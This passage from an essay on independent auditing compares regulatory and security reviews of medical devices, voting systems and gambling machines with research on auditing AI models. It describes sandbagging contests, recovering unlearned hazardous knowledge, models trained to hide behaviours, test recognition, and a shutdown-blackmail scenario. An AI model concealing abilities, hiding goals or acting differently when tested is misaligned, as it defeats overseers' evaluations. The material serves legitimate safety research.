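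Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. It cites a comparison by the security company Veracode in which open-source teams fixed vulnerabilities in 36 days on average, against 82 for commercial software. But the open-source programs had started with almost as many vulnerabilities, and a patch for a pacemaker needs far more testing than one for an office program. Publishing the code would not have saved Oukrop either, because his defibrillator had an electrical fault. Guidant already knew about the fault, but an outsider would have needed the company's failure reports to learn of it.

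The FDA's approach also makes practical sense. Many devices fail for reasons that aren't in the code, such as a weak battery or a screen that doesn't make clear whether a weight is in pounds or kilograms. Software failures account for 11.3 per cent of FDA recalls, according to a study reported by Medical Device Network. A 2001 study by Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn, which Sandler and colleagues also cite, found that basic testing would have caught 98 per cent of the software failures it analysed. If so, a regulator could prevent most of them by insisting on better tests, which it can do from the documents, without the source code.

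But the manufacturers had not done those tests, and the FDA's review of their processes had not revealed the omission. The CodeSonar result suggests a compromise in which the manufacturer must run an approved tool on its code and submit the full results. The code would stay at the company, where an inspector could repeat the analysis if the results looked doubtful. AI auditors could ask for the same arrangement when a developer refuses to release its code.

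### AI devices and updates approved in advance

In its 2023 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers of devices that use machine learning which methods they used, what data informed the model, how, when and where they collected the data, and what they did about possible biases.

In January 2025 the agency published a much longer draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its training, show that the test data are independent of the training data, and report results separately for relevant groups of patients. It also covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data, and plans for monitoring performance after release. As with other software, manufacturers would submit mostly descriptions and test results. This can work well for a device with a narrow task. A retinal screening program, for example,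 gives one of a few answers about one kind of image, and the manufacturer can compare those answers with doctors' diagnoses, but there is no comparable test set for a general chatbot.

Retraining changes a model's weights, and a manufacturer would normally need new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application. For AI devices, the FDA expects the plan to have three parts:

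- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for the data, retraining, testing and release of each new version;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company wants its retinal program to work with a new camera. Its plan might allow retraining on images from that camera, provided that a test on 400 patients with the disease shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new version detects at least 85 per cent of cases. If the new version detects 360 of the 400, its measured sensitivity is 90 per cent, with a margin of about 3 points either way, and the company can release it. If it detects only 344, or 86 per cent, the margin extends below 85 per cent and the company must keep the old version. Teaching the program to detect a second disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

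The company runs this test itself, and the FDA doesn't examine each new version before release. If the company tries 20 retrained versions on the same 400 patients, one may pass by luck, so a good protocol limits how often the company can reuse the test data. A similar plan could let an AI auditor agree in advance which updates need a new audit, but only for properties that a fixed test can measure.

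### What notified bodies in the EU may demand

In the European Union, notified bodies assess most devices that pose more than a low risk. Manufacturers choose and pay these bodies, as makers of gambling machines do with laboratories in Nevada. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer's technical file must describe how the manufacturer designed and developed the software and summarise the software's tests. The regulation doesn't list source code among the file's required contents, but a notified body may demand further tests or evidence if it can't otherwise judge whether the device complies.

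In the EU, the notified body that reviews a device's documentation also audits the factory, whereas the FDA divides this work between reviewers and inspectors. The 2017 text of the EU device regulation requires an audit at least once a year and an unannounced one at least every five years. Auditors can also visit important suppliers, which is useful when another company wrote the software. For AI in medical devices, the 2024 text of the EU AI Act lets the notified body access the trained model as a last resort, which the device regulation doesn't spell out.

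## What has source-code review found, and what has it missed?

In early 2020, two teams examined the same voting app within weeks of each other, one without its source code and the other with it. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison. More often, outside reviewers have found serious flaws in systems that a test laboratory had already approved.

### Voatz from outside and with the code

The Boston company Voatz made an app for voting by phone, mainly for soldiers overseas and other absentee voters. West Virginia used it in 2018, and Denver and counties in Utah and Oregon later piloted it.

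*The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, by Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, describes how the outside team, from MIT, downloaded Voatz's Android app, translated its compiled program back into readable form, and wrote a 1,200-line server to stand in for the company's. The team never connected to Voatz's servers, for legal and ethical reasons. In 2018, after a University of Michigan researcher analysed the app, Voatz reported the researcher to the authorities, and the FBI investigated.

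The MIT team found that someone who controlled a voter's phone could disable the Voatz app's malware detection, read the vote and change it. Someone watching the network might infer a vote from the length of the encrypted message. Voatz advertised a blockchain, a record shared among several computers to make past entries hard to alter. The team suspected that whoever controlled the company's server could change votes anyway, but it couldn't inspect the server to confirm this.

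Specter and colleagues had a copy of the compiled app to reverse-engineer, although they call this a purely black-box approach. Someone who queries a hosted AI model has no copy of the model to examine.

Voatz and Tusk Philanthropies, which had helped pay for the pilots, had meanwhile hired the security company Trail of Bits. Five engineers spent twelve person-weeks on the work. *Voatz Security Assessment* (Edwards, Smith and colleagues, 2020) lists 48 technical findings, 16 of high severity. The engineers confirmed five of the MIT team's six main claims, including the one about the server. For the sixth, they could not find the fix that Voatz said it had made to its apps.

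Voatz had dismissed the MIT study because it used an old version of the app and an imagined server. The engineers could settle the first point from the code, which had hardly changed in any way that mattered for security. They also found problems that nobody could have established from the app alone:

- The server trusted identifiers sent by the phone, so one voter could pass as another or cancel another's registration.
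- Developers had stored passwords and keys alongside the source code.
- Voatz said that a "mixnet" shuffled the votes to hide who had cast them, but the code the engineers received contained no mixnet.
- Anyone with administrative access to the servers could link votes to voters, alter votes and invalidate the audit trail.

The missing mixnet is especially relevant to AI audits. Voatz had made a specific claim about how its system worked, which an outside tester would have struggled to disprove. The engineers had the code, so they could look for the mixnet.

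The engineers' access had large gaps, however. Voatz never supplied the code of its audit website or most of the server settings the engineers requested. In the third week, they found that someone had deleted 883 files from the server's code just before handing it over. Most were files for filling databases, but some were documents that would have helped. A test server arrived on the second-to-last scheduled day, but the engineers couldn't attack it because other auditors were using it. Voatz gave them only the development version of the code, and the encryption settings on its live servers didn't match the one settings file it had provided.

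Voatz had been through several reviews before these two:

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, July 2018 | Mobile apps, apparently without source code | Four low-severity issues |
| TLDR Security, October 2018 | Architecture, cloud settings and company security, at a high level | Four high-severity issues, including storage permissions and password management |
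| ShiftState Security, December 2018 | Practices in the West Virginia election, without source code | Poor logging; malware detection had been off during the pilot |
| US Department of Homeland Security, October 2019 | Servers and logs for one week, without source code | No sign of a break-in; weak control of accounts |
| MIT, early 2020 | Android app and a substitute server | Six main vulnerabilities |
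| Trail of Bits, early 2020 | Most of the source code, and some documents | 48 technical findings |

Trail of Bits believed its review of Voatz's voting app was the first with access to the source code. Voatz's *Security Audits* lists earlier white-box tests, in 2016 and 2018, but the company offers the 2016 report only to clients. The National Cybersecurity Center's 2019 report was easy to mistake for a security review, but according to Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020), the center employed no security experts and had checked only whether the app met users' needs.

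Specter and colleagues report that West Virginia and a county in Washington dropped Voatz for the 2020 primaries because of the outside study. The code review found many more problems, 48 in all, but Voatz had fully fixed only eight of them when Trail of Bits checked in late February.

### California's review of approved systems

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned a "Top-to-Bottom Review" of voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that were already certified for use in the state. The review's leaders write in *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner 2007) that they received all the equipment, source code and technical information her office had. Separate teams read the code, attacked the machines and studied the documents.

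Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, describes the review of Sequoia's system. He and seven colleagues had less than two months to review more than 800,000 lines of code, and they spent the first week waiting for the code to arrive. They had no voting machines in their laboratory and relied on the team that was attacking the machines elsewhere.

The reviewers found serious weaknesses in all three systems. Malicious software could spread from one voting machine to the county's central computers, and from there to every machine at the next election. One manufacturer had used its own name as a fixed password. Blaze was struck by how elementary most of the mistakes were and couldn't explain how the systems had passed certification.

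Some of the worst weaknesses in Hart's voting system came from its design rather than from programming errors. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) found that the system's components mostly trusted anything that appeared to be another Hart component. Hart had also deliberately built in the network functions that an attacker could misuse. A reviewer who checked each line against a coding standard could have missed these weaknesses.

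The laboratories had received source code too, so lack of access doesn't explain what they missed. *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) compared the reports of the two laboratories Diebold had hired. One of them, Wyle, described its hardware tests in detail, but for the source code it seems to have relied heavily on automated tools that look for breaches of coding rules. Wyle also reported that it had not tested whether the machines met the requirement to protect vote data against tampering during an election, possibly because it considered that the other laboratory's job.

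That laboratory, Ciber, covered Diebold's central election software in 16 pages, without explaining which tests it had run. Diebold's description of its protections against tampering included a chapter copied from a Microsoft guide to Windows NT, although the server supplied to California ran Windows 2000. An attentive reviewer should have sent the description back for correction. The security rules that Diebold filed with Ciber were also much stricter than those in the manuals it gave counties, so Ciber had assessed the system under rules that many counties may never have known about.

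Ciber's problems went beyond Diebold. *Project EVEREST* (Brunner, 2007) reports that in 2006 the Election Assistance Commission barred Ciber from testing new machines, partly because the company couldn't document that it was running all the required tests. By then Ciber had helped approve more than half of all nationally qualified voting systems.

*Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006) reports that the laboratories had also not properly examined a set of small programs, called scripts, that ran on Diebold's machines.

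On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems and approved them again on stricter conditions. The California Secretary of State still publishes those decisions alongside the researchers' reports.

### Ohio's parallel teams

Later that year Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar study called EVEREST. It covered systems from Hart, ES&S and Premier, as Diebold's voting business was now called. A security company, MicroSolved, attacked all three systems without source code. University teams examined the same systems during the same two months and had access to both the machines and the source code.

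Both groups found serious vulnerabilities in every system, so reading the code wasn't necessary to show that the systems were weak. Their results differed most clearly on Hart's electronic voting units. MicroSolved described the units as "quite resistant to physical attack" and found no way to reach their operating system, but the university team that read Hart's code concluded that an attacker could get around every authentication mechanism in the system. California's reviewers had already found that voters could take over the units through a network connection. MicroSolved's failure to break in was therefore poor evidence that the units were secure.

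Poll workers activated ES&S's voting machines with a small hardware token, and sensitive functions also required a password. Aviv, Cerný and colleagues found in the source code that the software recognised another kind of token that skipped the passwords (*Security Evaluation of ES&S Voting Machines and Election Management System*). None of the manuals they received mentioned this token, so an outsider would have had to guess that it existed.

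The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the teams also differed in other ways. The university groups included specialists in electronic security, and the group that examined Premier's system could also read California's unredacted findings.

Brunner asked county election officials to assess the reports. They rated MicroSolved's highly, but accused the academics of bias and complained that the academics' reports gave few remedies and no estimate of how likely each attack was. The academics had said that judging likelihood was outside their task. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that California's attack teams had likewise ignored any safeguards that counties might have added. The officials had a point, since a county needs to know which attacks a locked room and two witnesses would prevent. But the reviewers couldn't assume that every polling place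 would follow its procedures.

### Swiss Post publishes its code

In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new online voting system developed by the Spanish company Scytl. The system's servers shuffled encrypted votes to hide who had cast them. Each server also had to produce a mathematical proof that it hadn't changed any votes.

In March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that this proof could not be trusted. It was sound only if nobody knew a hidden relationship between certain numbers, but the software didn't make the server show that it had chosen those numbers safely. A dishonest operator could therefore have altered votes and still produced a proof that passed. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni independently found the same flaw.

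Outside auditors had already examined the system. Swiss Post said the flaw had been discovered in 2017 but Scytl had not fully corrected it. Evidently nobody had checked the repair well enough. An auditor who reports a problem should also examine the new version, as Trail of Bits did with Voatz.

Swiss Post also invited the public to attack a running copy of the system for four weeks. About 3,200 people registered, and none managed to change votes undetected. People who read the code and understood this kind of cryptography could see the flaw in the proof, but a general software auditor could have read the same lines and missed it. Swiss Post suspended online voting before the May 2019 votes, after researchers found another flaw that affected the version already in use.

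### Predictable slot machines

From about 2011, a group based in Russia won money from older Novomatic and Aristocrat slot machines by predicting when they would pay out. Regulators had approved the machines, which used software random number generators, and Aristocrat said its machines met strict technical standards.

That may well be true, since predictable numbers can pass every statistical test. A laboratory that followed the usual practice would have had the generator's source code and could have considered whether its numbers were predictable. Public accounts don't include the conclusions of the reviewers of these machines, so it isn't clear whether the reviewers overlooked the weakness or thought it impractical to exploit.

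The Russian group had less access than a laboratory. Its mathematician reportedly worked out how the machines' random-number generators behaved by reverse-engineering the software, without the manufacturers' source code. Ron Harris, the Nevada regulator's employee who rigged slot machines, had also learnt to predict a keno game, in which players bet on numbers drawn by a computer. In 1995 his accomplice used the method to win $100,000 in Atlantic City. Both Harris and the Russian group had searched for a way to win, which is not part of a statistical test.

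### Eddie Tipton's lottery fraud

Eddie Tipton worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied American state lotteries with computers for drawing numbers. He wrote the random number software and added code that took effect on three dates a year if certain other conditions held. The computer then chose from a small set of numbers that he could work out in advance. He and his associates won or claimed prizes from five lotteries between 2005 and 2011. In 2017 an Iowa court sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

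The generator behaved properly on all other dates, so a laboratory could have tested hundreds of millions of draws without noticing anything wrong. Someone reading the source code would have been much more likely to notice the problem, because a random number generator rarely needs to check the date.

But the laboratory may never have had the rogue code. In 2016 the Associated Press reported that Tipton's code was added after a security company had audited the computer. If so, a more careful reading would not have helped. To catch the change, someone independent of Tipton would have had to compare the installed program with the audited one before each draw. Investigators eventually found the code in a computer that Wisconsin had kept.

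### Looking for attacks and checking a list

Reviewers working from a checklist confirm listed properties, such as that the code checks its inputs. In an adversarial review, they start with what an attacker might want, such as changing a vote unnoticed, and look for any way to achieve it. The California and Ohio teams used this approach to find weaknesses that arose from several components working together, even where each component worked as its designers intended.

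Checklists still make reviews more consistent and remind reviewers to look for dull but important faults. MicroSolved also compared each system with twelve basic security practices, and Hart's met none. The results of an adversarial review depend more on who does it, and a second team may find different faults.

None of the large reviews had time to read everything carefully. At the pace of 150 lines an hour mentioned earlier, and with a 40-hour week, the figures are roughly:

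| Review | Lines of code | Hours needed to read them all | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, Voatz | 168,000 | 1,100 | 480 |
| California, Sequoia | 800,000 | 5,300 | 2,600 |
| Ohio, ES&S | 670,000 | 4,500 | 2,800 |

Matt Bishop, who helped lead the California review, said its major problem was lack of time, according to Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*. The ES&S team therefore concentrated on the code where it expected the most trouble: encryption, random numbers, memory management and input handling. This takes more skill than sampling 1 per cent of the lines, but it is better at finding weaknesses an attacker could use.

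Source-code review works less well against a deliberate trick, which could be anywhere in the code. Blaze thought that a well-disguised "backdoor", a hidden way into a system, would be almost impossible to detect. He added that these systems had so many accidental flaws that an attacker would hardly have needed a backdoor.

Publication also made a difference. Ciber's 16 pages could support an approval as long as few people outside the certification process read them. The MIT team and Trail of Bits both published their findings on Voatz, so anyone can compare them with each other and with the company's objections. Bishop and Wagner say California's reviewers had to write carefully to convey how serious the flaws were without giving attackers instructions.

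Laboratories could also learn more from problems that appear after approval. Hall proposed in 2011 that they use reports of faults in real elections to improve their tests. Testing can miss such problems, as in the slot machine fraud, where casinos noticed suspicious winnings on machines that had already passed.

We can't tell from these cases how often laboratories fail. The public usually never hears about a serious fault that a laboratory finds and the manufacturer fixes before approval, and in Nevada the laboratory has to keep its findings confidential. California and Ohio also chose to investigate systems that people already distrusted. The voting reviews found ways to change results but did not show that anyone had used them.

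They also don't separate the value of source code from the value of skilled reviewers who have time and are trying to find flaws. To measure the value of source code alone, someone would have to plant known flaws in a system and give equally skilled teams different levels of access. Researchers have begun to do this with AI models.

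## What do activations and weights reveal that queries do not?

Queries can miss behaviour that is rare or that appears only outside tests. Access to activations or weights can help with both. But in experiments where researchers planted flaws in models and gave auditors different tools, careful prompting often worked at least as well as internal access. The clearest exception is fine-tuning, which has repeatedly brought out abilities that prompts missed.

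### A one-in-a-million behaviour

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of conversations. An auditor who tests n independent conversations will miss the behaviour with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, the results are:

| Conversations tested | Probability of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 5% |

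A service with 100 million conversations a day would give the dangerous advice about 100 times in that day. An auditor can automate three million queries but then needs a program to check the replies. If that program wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, the auditor gets about 3,000 false alarms and three real cases.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast a rare behaviour from a limited test. The auditor estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to rarer cases. Access to token probabilities makes the first step easier.

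Both methods assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, which fails when a behaviour has a specific trigger. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. A tester who never claims to work at Anthropic won't see this, however many conversations they try. If the trigger is an exact phrase, guessing it is impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 four-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 300 years.

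If a model recognises tests and never misbehaves in them, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

### Four techniques and the access they need

| Technique | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, or a developer's server that runs the probe and returns scores | Labelled examples of the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large amount of text | Computing power to train it, unless someone already has |
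| Steering | Ability to alter activations while the model runs | Pairs of contrasting prompts |
| Fine-tuning | Ability to train the model, possibly through the developer's interface | Examples of the task or the suspected behaviour |

### Linear probes

To detect dishonesty with a linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, an auditor would:

1. Run the model on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations at one layer.
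2. Find a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones. These weights are the probe.
3. Run the model on new text, calculate the weighted sum for each token, and take the average.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) scores text this way to check whether a model has recognised a test. Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but suppose there were only two, and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. Three tokens with activations (3, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 4) would score 5, 0 and 4, an average of 3. If honest answers normally average below 1, the auditor should examine this answer more closely.

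A probe can easily learn the wrong property. If all the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and all the ordinary prompts are chat, a probe meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test may detect only multiple-choice questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that prompt format can confound probes in this way. Auditors therefore need to check a probe on data from a different source before they trust it.

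*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the UK AI Security Institute tried probes under realistic pressure. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which scored badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of three or four people had to find those two. In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes for deception, but it was not allowed to train the models.

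The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly suspected all three harmless ones.

Prompting failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes did better, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But the red team had also trained the models to have odd habits unrelated to sandbagging, such as overusing double negatives, and these triggered the probes too. The blue team had no good way to tell the correct alarms from the false ones.

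### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities

In the second phase of the contest, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers per task. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team found the sandbagging model it had missed earlier, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the harmless models too.

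Detecting sandbagging and removing it are therefore different problems. An auditor can use a model's score after training to judge how capable it is, without establishing whether it was concealing anything. But training on other tasks didn't work, so to find out what a model can do with a dangerous pathogen, someone would have to write at least one correct answer to a question about dangerous pathogens.

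*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts and internal access on a larger scale. The researchers used eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular knowledge, to make Llama 3 8B, a small open model, forget hazardous biology. This produced 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the activations or weights.

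Here is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would give about 25 per cent.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
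| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Most of the knowledge was still there after Representation Rerouting, but an auditor with only prompts would have concluded that the method had worked almost perfectly. After the attacks, the models typically recovered to about their original score or somewhat below it, which suggests that the attacks restored old knowledge rather than teaching new facts. Tamper Attack Resistance, the one method that resisted the attacks, had damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

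Fine-tuning needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what a cleverer prompt might achieve, even if customers can't train the model. The exceptions show that it is not a guaranteed upper limit, and all these models came from one small base model.

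Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that fine-tuning can also reveal behaviours, because a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They made five pairs of models in which one model had a flaw, such as omitting obvious risks, that appeared only when the prompt said nobody would review the reply. Ten kinds of prompt attack did not distinguish the flawed models from their counterparts.

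The researchers then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the flaw, updating only a random 5 per cent of the trainable weights. The models with the hidden flaw learned it faster than their counterparts. If the researchers updated too many weights, every model learned the flaw, and if they updated too few, none did.

Kane and colleagues compare behaviours by dividing the score after limited training by the score after full training. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model whose output sometimes includes false statements that it has run code. With 5 per cent of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search of prompts had found in the model. The result is valuable because nobody had planted the false statements about running code.

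The auditor needs to suspect the behaviour and write examples of it, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method would not have found a flaw that nobody had thought of. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Sparse autoencoders and the 2025 auditing game

A probe finds only what the auditor is looking for. An auditor can get ideas of what to look for from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down each activation into a few patterns called features. Its first part turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second part rebuilds the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few non-zero numbers. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, so one feature might represent chocolate and another might represent AI regulation.

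An auditor learns little from common features. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each feature by multiplying its average strength in a prompt by the logarithm of one over its overall frequency. A feature with strength 5 that appears in half of all tokens scores 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5. A feature with strength 2 that appears in one token in a thousand scores 2 × ln 1,000, or about 13.8, so it ranks higher.

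Anthropic tested such tools in 2025 in an "auditing game". Its researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models, which score a model's answers during training, shared 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to discover that the model behaved oddly in order to exploit known errors in reward models.

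Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four human teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, which makes it weaker evidence for internal access than it first appears.

Later experiments that replaced human auditors with AI agents help to separate the two. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42 per cent. Sparse autoencoders and a tool for searching the training data were both key. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents succeeded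 with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have been largely an indirect way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool meant to work without training data. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under audit. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the auditor reads the descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool but no training data won the auditing game 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools.

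The activations revealed something that queries had not, but anyone with the relevant training data and a good search term could find it more easily. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the new tool added nothing. Agents with the data from all stages did worse because they mostly searched the later stages.

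The descriptions are also unreliable in their details. In one case, the tool described phrases that were nowhere in the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had a model score true descriptions of activations against false ones. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It scored higher in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons with versions of itself that contained one to four falsified claims, when chance would give 50. Auditors can therefore put some trust in the general theme of a description but very little in any single claim.

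More training doesn't necessarily solve this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks, although the paper's changes to the method reduced false claims. The tool also takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation and building it requires training two copies of the model. An outside auditor would need the weights to do that training, or a developer willing to do it for them.

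### Steering

Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. To steer a model towards honesty, an auditor records its activations for honest and dishonest versions of the same prompt and subtracts the dishonest activations from the honest ones. If the honest version gives (4, 1) and the dishonest one (1, 2), the difference is (3, −1). The auditor then adds this difference to the activations as the model answers a new question, so (2, 2) becomes (5, 1), and compares the answer with the one the model gives without steering.

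Steering doesn't require a guess about what the model is concealing, but the altered answers can mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. *Steering Awareness* (2025) presents evidence that models can also notice the pattern added to steer them, and argues that such a pattern is harder to hide from them than clues in a prompt.

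### Does internal access beat good prompting?

AuditBench is the broadest comparison so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

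| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | What the tool requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary queries | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with many generated prompts | Control over the exact text the model continues | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | Same | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with many generated prompts | Same | 51.6% |
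| Steering towards honesty | Ability to alter activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools work because a language model will continue any text. Models trained not to reveal a secret in their replies may still reveal it when they write the user's message. Cywiński and colleagues obtained similar results with models that concealed a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. One of their most effective techniques was to begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". Sparse autoencoders also helped, but less.

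Researchers class these techniques as black-box because they use only text, but many public chatbots don't allow them. An auditor would need a special interface that lets them write any part of the conversation. A developer gives up little by granting this access, since the interface reveals no weights or activations.

Internal tools helped with some models. One group of models criticised proposed AI laws. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI regulation, it succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 15 when it wrote the start of a model's reply and had the model continue. Across the models that were easiest to audit, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

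Part of the problem was the agent, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model and had a limited budget for each investigation. In one case, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming tests, which were relevant to the audited model's habit of cheating on such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions. A more capable agent or a human expert might have recognized that these features mattered.

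Better tools also help. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an improved form of honesty steering on the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Steering raised the agent's success rate from 42–44 per cent to 83–91 per cent. The best prompting tool had reached 83–87 per cent on the same kinds of models. A good internal tool can therefore match good prompting, but an auditor who has to choose one should probably start with prompting.

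It isn't clear how far these results apply to real models, because the researchers planted all the flaws through brief extra training. Such training leaves recognisable traces in a model's activations and weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses those traces by comparing a model's weights with those of an earlier version. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out, in which case internal tools would work less well on it than they did in these experiments. On the hardest AuditBench models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points.

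Audits work much better when a model doesn't conceal its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent audited five models, three of which Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. The auditors identified all three and cleared the two harmless models.

### Models that recognise tests

Auditors already have trouble with models that detect tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often included statements that it was being tested. An evaluator gets no such warning when a model detects a test but its outputs don't mention it.

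In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a natural language autoencoder, which converts activations into text, produced phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

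The tool found similar signs in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular programming benchmark and under 1 per cent in real conversations. These percentages are only rough measures of what the model recognised, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read only 50 tokens per transcript, and in the blackmail test the tool detected recognition less often than the model openly stated it. The difference between tests and real use is more informative, especially since rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic reduced the signs or left them unchanged in all eleven tests where this was tried.

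During the same audit before release, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from recognising tests. They compared its activations on two matched prompts, one with a statement that it was being tested and one without, and subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. In the three tests where signs of recognition were common enough to measure, stronger steering reduced both the spoken and the unspoken signs. An auditor can then check whether the model behaves worse when those signs are reduced, which is hard to learn from its normal replies.

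*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether two models looked safer than they were because they recognised they were being tested. Steering them away from test recognition did not increase their self-preservation scores, so recognition had probably not made them look safer. But steering one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, towards recognition cut its score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. A model that noticed tests more readily could therefore have looked considerably safer.

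In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling a model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation changed its behaviour more than steering it by altering its activations did. However, a more suspicious model may not believe the prompt, whereas steering doesn't depend on persuading it.

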